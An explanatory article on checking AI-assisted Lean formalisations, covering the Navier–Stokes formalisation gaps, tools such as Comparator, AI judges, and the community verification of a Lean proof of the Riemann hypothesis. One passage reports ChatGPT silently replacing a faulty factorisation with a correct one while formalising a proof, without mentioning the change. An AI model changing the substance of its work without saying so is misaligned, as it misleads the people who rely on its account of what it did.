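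The disproof of the conjecture no longer depends on OpenAI's groups. In *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) disproved it with a different pair of groups, found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the critique's claim that the conjecture remains open was wrong. Zhou had a draft by 27 July, a few days before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties and gives a simple reason why the two basic ones differ, since only one contains elements of order four. Kallel and El Louadi found no published reading of OpenAI's 223-line statement by a specialist as of late August.

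### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

A formal theorem can match a paper's theorem but have a different proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn against taking a Lean check as evidence that the written argument is right. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change, and the result compiled.

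They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. One lemma in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. For another step, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

Bastounis and colleagues concede that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They quote OpenAI as saying that its code formalises the "results" in the papers, which is a weaker claim than saying that it formalises the arguments.

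The paper's version of the lemma also looks right. If the input has *m* + 4 derivatives, its Fourier coefficient at frequency *k* shrinks like |*k*|^−(*m* + 4). Solving the equation and taking *m* derivatives multiplies that by about |*k*|^(*m* + 1). This leaves |*k*|^−3, which has a finite sum over the whole-number frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean version is cruder, but the final theorem did not need the sharper one.

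The warning matters most to people who want to reuse a lemma from the paper, because the Lean check does not cover the lemma. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, since whether an expression is well defined can depend on problems harder than the halting problem. Their argument leaves open how well a program does on ordinary papers, and people cannot always tell whether an expression is well defined either.

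The informal problem may not be quite what mathematicians had in mind. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. The official wording accepts a blow-up that needs a smooth outside force, whereas most interest had been in fluids without one. A formal statement that translated the official wording perfectly would have the same loophole.

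### Ways to check a statement

Nobody can prove that a formal statement expresses the intended question, but there are several ways to make a mismatch less likely.

The simplest way to make a formal statement easier to check is to give people less to read. *Tiling 3D Space by (Translates of) a Single Polycube is Undecidable* (2026) shows that no program can always decide whether copies of a given shape made of cubes can fill space. The proof is long, but the paper puts the main definitions and theorems in one file, using definitions from Mathlib and one other library. A second file connects these to the versions in the long proof, and nobody needs to read it because Lean checks the connection. Mickus and Petkevičius give the general rule that readers have to check a theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on. Readers can skip the lemmas inside a finished proof, because a strange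 one can do no harm.

The proof must also establish the statement people read, and a tool called Comparator checks this. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, describes its setup. One file, the challenge, contains the theorem with a placeholder instead of a proof, and another contains the proposed proof. Comparator checks that the second file proves the same theorem as the first and uses only permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious, which by its definition includes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. But *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that Comparator does not check whether the challenge file expresses the original question.

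AI systems can also look for mismatches. For *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of research problems in computer science, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 writes a Lean statement of each problem, and a separate run of the same model translates it back into English without seeing the original. Three more runs of GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 then vote on whether the two English versions match. In a second vote, three runs of each model check whether the statement can be satisfied trivially, for example because its assumptions contradict each other. A statement passes only if at least two of the three runs of each model accept it in both votes.

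Such judges make mistakes. Mickus and Petkevičius cite results from LeanTrail, a project that matches papers with Lean code. In 17.9% of the cases where Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that Lean code covered a claim, the Lean version was weaker. GPT-6 Sol made no mistakes of this kind, but it recognised only 52.4% of the claims that the code did cover. A cautious judge like GPT-6 Sol is useful for accepting statements, though people would still have to examine about half of the good ones. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, adds an AI review to each entry, under a policy stating that this is not expert review.

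The remaining method is to test definitions by what follows from them. For example, if a definition of a sporadic group is right, one should be able to prove that the group has the known number of elements. Tau Ceti's policy is to distrust AI-written definitions at first and to gain confidence in them as reviewers try to find fault with them and later results build on them. A wrong definition could pass a few such tests but is much less likely to pass many, especially if people chose the tests independently.

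### The Riemann hypothesis from release to acceptance

The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case than the classification of finite simple groups, because people had agreed on the formal statement before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll reported on the statement in a journal paper in July 2025, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof.

In Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2, with two exclusions. The first is the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, written as −2(*n* + 1) because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The same detail caused the error in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The second is *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign one.

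A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll tested this part of the library by using it to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. The derivation that Sutherland later checked in Lean gives further support by connecting Mathlib's statement to inequalities about whole numbers, which anyone unsure about the zeta function can read instead.

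Alpöge released a four-page note and the Lean code, but no written proof. He explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. So there was nothing for a referee to referee. The community answered four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier for judging any claim that a proof "is checked in Lean":

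1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains most of the early checks. Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, ran them with the help of Claude Code on the day of the release. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones, which ruled out the possibility that someone had altered Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis while keeping its name.

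Sutherland next had Lean's kernel recheck every module. He also exported the proof as plain data, which other checkers could read without running any of the project's code. The independent kernel nanoda accepted the export in about 28 minutes, and a newer version of con-leche accepted it in a little over three. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of type it used. The checker lean4lean hit its default limit on steps in five modules, all with heavy calculations, and accepted them once he raised the limit.

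Sutherland used con-leche's comparison mode to match the theorems against a challenge file that contained only the five statements and imported only Mathlib. He also noted that "generalised Riemann hypothesis", which can refer to several conjectures, here covered only Dirichlet L-functions.

The next day the Lean community declared that all four of Buzzard's criteria were satisfied. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, so the result did not depend on Sutherland's computer or on an AI system from the company where Alpöge works. The community added that there are formal proofs, "relative to set theory", that neither con-leche nor con-ron can accept a false proof. It said this to answer worries that Lean's logic might be flawed, though it will not reassure anyone who doubts the set theory.

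| Buzzard's question | What programs did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Lean confirmed that the definitions were well formed | Experts had read Mathlib's definitions and agreed that they express the Riemann hypothesis |
| Does the code compile? | Lean compiled 175,187 modules | Volunteers chose to repeat this on their own machines |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools matched the theorem to the challenge file | Someone wrote the challenge file, which others could read |
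| Is the proof valid? | Several kernels accepted the exported proof | Users accepted the three axioms and the theory behind them |

For a theorem like this, the human part was small and mostly finished in advance. Agreeing that the mathematics was correct took about a day. For the classification of finite simple groups, the first row of such a table would contain thousands of lines that perhaps nobody has read.

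Understanding the proof takes longer. The compact version that appeared on 25 November contained about 76,000 lines of code, and by the next day it had passed checks with six kernels. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, people were starting to write accounts for human readers. One 265-page guide reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but did not prove them. AI agents had written a commentary on the compact version, but no human had refereed it.
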